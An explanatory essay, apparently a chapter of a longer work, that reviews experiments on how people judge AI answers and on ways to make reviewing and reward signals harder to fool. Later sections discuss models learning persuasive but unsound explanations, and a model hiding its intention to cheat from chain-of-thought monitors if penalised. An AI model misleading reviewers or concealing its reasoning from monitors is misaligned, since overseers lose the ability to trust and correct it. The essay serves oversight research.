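A person and an AI can do well together even if the person never sees through a bad argument. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people who could chat with a language model did better on difficult exam questions than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it, but in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation.

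In the 399 conversations about factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who reached the wrong one had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On questions about stories too long to read in full in the time available, the number of messages made no difference, which fits this explanation. But people may also send more messages when a question is hard, so the pattern doesn't prove they used this strategy.

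The strategy can beat the model without any skill at judging arguments. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model gets a share m right, whether or not the reviewer knows them. Then:

gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

If the reviewer knows the answers to 30% of the questions (k) and the model gets 70% right (m), the pair scores 79%, which is 9 points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. In both cases, the reviewer misses every wrong answer on the questions they don't know.

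### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that people would rarely know the answer to. They gave each of 192 participants four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, participants got 55% right. They could then question GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each option.

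Those who read both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than someone who copied its answers. The 4-point difference could easily be chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of 10 points.

The arguments made people more cautious. Participants' average shift towards the model's answer would take someone from 50% confidence to about 83% without the arguments, but only to 74% with them. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

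Across both groups, participants answered 72 of those 192 questions correctly. But they also got about 103 of the other 576 wrong, where the model was right, so overruling it left them with about 31 fewer correct answers overall. The 72 correct answers also overstate how well people resisted the model, because in 20 of those cases it gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that people would find no contradictions if a model's errors were consistent.

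### Why two-sided explanations help in some experiments

These results look less encouraging than those of Palod and colleagues, whose participants seemed to do well with a case for and a case against each answer. The difference may come mainly from how often the AI was wrong. Compared with a one-sided explanation, the two-sided one lowered acceptance by 11 points for wrong answers and by 6 points for right ones. If those figures are accurate, the effect on overall accuracy depends on the share of wrong answers, w:

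change in accuracy = 11w − 6(1 − w)

Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, so overall accuracy rose by 2.5 points. If only a quarter were wrong, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the same two-sided explanation would lower accuracy by 1.75 points. It helps only when more than about 35% of the answers are wrong.

A developer might still want two-sided explanations for a more accurate model. If a quarter of the model's answers are wrong, they are worth using when approving a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

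Recchia and colleagues cite similar results from Kenton and others, who used weak language models to judge a stronger one. Seeing both sides improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model was wrong and reduced it when that model was right, with no consistent overall gain. Another difference between the experiments is that participants in the Recchia experiment could ask the model questions, which may have given even those without the arguments some idea of the case against its answer.

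When two answers in a preference comparison disagree and both show their work, reviewers see an argument for each side. In the triangle example, only the wrong answer has an argument, because answer A is just "30 cm". A simple remedy to test is to give both answers explanations of similar length before reviewers compare them.

### Twenty minutes of research

People might judge answers better if they had more time and could look things up. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also got six AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

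Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without them got 74%. Copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve on copying it.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, one participant who accepted a wrong answer explains, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe.

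Some increase in confidence is reasonable if you look for a problem and don't find one. Suppose the AI is right on 75 of 100 questions, and research exposes 10 of its 25 wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one:

1. After the research, 90 answers still look fine, and 75 of them are right.
2. The reader should therefore become 83% confident in each of these, including the 15 that are wrong.
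3. The reader should have no confidence in the 10 exposed answers.
4. Average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 50%.

A reader can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but useful research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average. In the experiment, average confidence in them rose. Confirmation bias could explain the rise, but participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little when they first read its answers, which would make part of the rise a reasonable correction. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 questions, so a few with misleading search results could have had a large effect on the average.

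The suggestions were unlikely to help, because experts thought only 39% of those for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The suggestions made participants slower to accept GPT-4's right answers but no slower to accept its wrong ones. GPT-4 had also written these suggestions for finding mistakes in its own answers.

### When is checking worth the effort?

People may accept wrong answers partly because checking them seems to take more effort than it is worth. Vasconcelos et al. (2022) proposed and tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. When a task was hard to do unaided, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction, because people used them. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied more on wrong predictions. A bonus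 for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. Participants were willing to give up some money for an AI with clearer explanations.

On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking easy enough to compete with simply trusting the AI. A simplified version of the idea is that a reader checks an answer if:

p × d × v > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal this, v is the value of finding out and c is the cost of checking. In the second half of the experiment with freelancers, participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. GPT-4 was wrong a quarter of the time. If 20 minutes of research would have exposed one in five of its errors, the research was worth an average of 0.25 × 0.2 × $15 = 75 cents in bonuses. Participants also received a flat fee of $17.50 per question for their time, whether or not they found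 an error.

The formula also suggests why an argument and a piece of evidence can have opposite effects. A persuasive argument lowers the reader's estimate of p, so checking seems less necessary. A document that the reader can consult in seconds lowers c. The steps in answer B do both, because they make the answer look careful and show a sum, 5 + 12 + 13, that anyone can check. Whether they help depends on whether the reader checks it.

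### Evidence on the same screen

A fact-checking experiment suggests that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from an AI that was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. They could open two documents on the same page, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

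One group got an explanation of the verdict. Another was told why the AI was more or less certain, for example because the documents conflicted. The third got neither explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Gap (points) | 36.6 | 39.3 | 37.3 |
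| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The gap between their responses to right and wrong verdicts was about 37 points, much larger than in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, where it never exceeded about 5. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because "do more research" is a safer choice than rejecting an answer outright. Only about 28% of people in the trivia experiment clicked on any link, whereas all but three participants here opened at least one document.

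Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence in front of them. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what difference the documents made. It was also too small to rule out that explanations do harm. People used wrong verdicts 4 points more often when the AI explained them than when it didn't, and the true difference could be from about −4 to +12 points. That range includes the rise of almost 7 points that explanations produced in the trivia experiment.

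The explanations did make people less likely to read all the documents. This might be efficient, since the explanations picked out the relevant parts, but it would be risky if a model quoted selectively, as Warren and colleagues point out.

Easy access to evidence doesn't ensure that people judge it well, since participants also responded to cues that carried little information. They used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was lower, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty didn't predict accuracy. Some participants found documents more credible if they contained statistics, even without knowing the source.

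### Code and citations

When an answer comes from a calculation, the model can show the calculation instead of arguing for the result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this, using a chatbot that analysed visits to an online shop. Participants rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the computer code and its output, and a third saw the statements with a citation that opened a panel listing the steps of the analysis and their results in plain form.

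There were two experiments, each with 90 people. All the statements in the first were correct, but four of the ten in the second were wrong. For example, one wrong statement was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the figure in the data was 1,844 times.

| | Statement only | Code | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
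| Correct statements, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot, second experiment | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

The first experiment alone couldn't show whether people had checked anything, because trusting any statement with support would have given the same result. The second is more informative because people who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones higher than the correct ones, while those who saw citations rated them almost 5 points lower.

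However, much of that difference may come from the error highlighting rather than the citations. The system highlighted each wrong claim in red and marked the conflicting number or step in the panel, so participants didn't have to find the errors themselves. The experiment can't separate the two effects because no group saw citations without the red marks.

The results for code are less dramatic but may be better evidence that showing the calculation helps. Nothing marked the errors in the code, and 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. The group still rated wrong statements 2.4 points below correct ones, perhaps because they could compare a statement with the printed output. But wrong statements averaged 0.03, which means many people weren't sure the statements were wrong, and this group gave the chatbot the highest rating for reliability.

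Law and colleagues also caution that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, not whether people made better decisions.

### Changing what reviewers record

Developers could ask reviewers to rate correctness and presentation separately, rather than only choose between answers. In the triangle example, a reviewer who notices the false sum could give answer A 10 out of 10 for correctness and 3 for presentation, and answer B 2 and 9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, A scores 8.6 and B scores 3.4, so the reviewer can reward B's clear layout without making the wrong answer win.

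This addresses the first and third claims, that people like visible reasoning and that they back errors they have noticed. It doesn't help when a reviewer misses the false sum and gives B 10 for correctness. Presentation can also affect the correctness rating, as an assertive tone seemed to do for the crowdworkers Hosking and colleagues studied.

Asking reviewers to mark errors *before* they choose would at least show which failure has occurred. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers prefer B:

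- 45 mark no error and choose B.
- 15 mark the false sum and choose B.
- 40 mark the false sum and choose A.

The first group missed the error, and the second may have backed it. A reward model trained on all 100 choices would score B 0.41 points above A, while one trained only on the choices of the 55 reviewers who found the error would score A 0.98 points above B. But on difficult questions the developer may not know which marked errors are real, and keeping only reviewers who mark something would favour people who find fault with everything. Marking errors might also change the choices that follow, which would help training but make the third claim harder to study.

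Expert reviewers should be less easily swayed when their expertise makes an answer easy to check. But Chen, Li and colleagues found that trained tutors still often followed the AI's mistakes. Legal or medical experience also made no significant difference among the freelancers, though few of them were likely to be specialists, so that result is weak evidence about expert review.

Another option is to have an AI criticise the answer before a person judges it. The red marks in the online shop experiment show how well this can work when the critique is specific and always right. Real critiques include false alarms. Park and colleagues gave a model definitions of the errors to look for, and it found 79% of omissions but also flagged 20% of clean arguments. If one argument in ten omits a necessary step, 1,000 arguments would produce 79 correct flags and 180 false ones, so more than two thirds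 of the flags would be false. A critique that points to something the reviewer can verify, such as a number in a table, would do less harm when it is wrong.

Developers can also tell reviewers the correct answer after each judgement. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this feedback made students much warier of an AI that was always wrong. It works only for questions with known answers, but developers could mix some of these into reviewers' other work.

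### Hiding the reasoning trace from graders

Developers can also hide the reasoning trace from the grader so that the trace can't sway it. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a trace and then a response, and the grader scores only the response. Training still changes the trace, because it reinforces whatever thinking led to a high score, but the model gets no direct reward for making the trace look convincing.

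The main purpose is to keep the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought) useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a trace may contain things that training discourages in the response, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can read the trace and flag them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of cheating, which is easier to detect when the model states its intention in the trace. If graders penalised such statements, the model might learn to leave them out and cheat anyway.

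Keeping the reasoning trace hidden from graders takes some care. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored the trace during some training of recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

This remedy protects the trace, but not the explanation that a user reads. If the model writes worked steps in its response, the grader sees them and may reward them for sounding right. A model could therefore learn to write persuasive but unsound explanations even if its ungraded trace is honest.

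### What a reward for right answers leaves unchecked

When an answer can be checked, developers can reward only the result and ignore the explanation. If the correct answer is 30 cm, "30 cm" earns 1 and "32 cm" earns 0, however well either is explained. This removes the incentive to persuade a reviewer that a wrong answer is right. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained this way misled evaluators less.

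A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 60 questions and gets 57 right, then uses an unreliable shortcut on another 40 and gets 24 right. If every right answer earns a reward, 24 of the 81 rewards, or about 30%, reinforce the shortcut. A process reward model would catch only some of these cases, since even the corrected version gave credit to nearly half of the wrong steps.

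A reward based only on the answer also gives the model no incentive to explain that answer well or faithfully. Adding a reviewer's rating of the explanation brings back the incentive to persuade. Developers could instead reward explanations for helping readers judge answers correctly, using a mix of answers they already know to be right or wrong. The explanations in the trivia experiment would receive very little reward by that standard, because they raised agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts.
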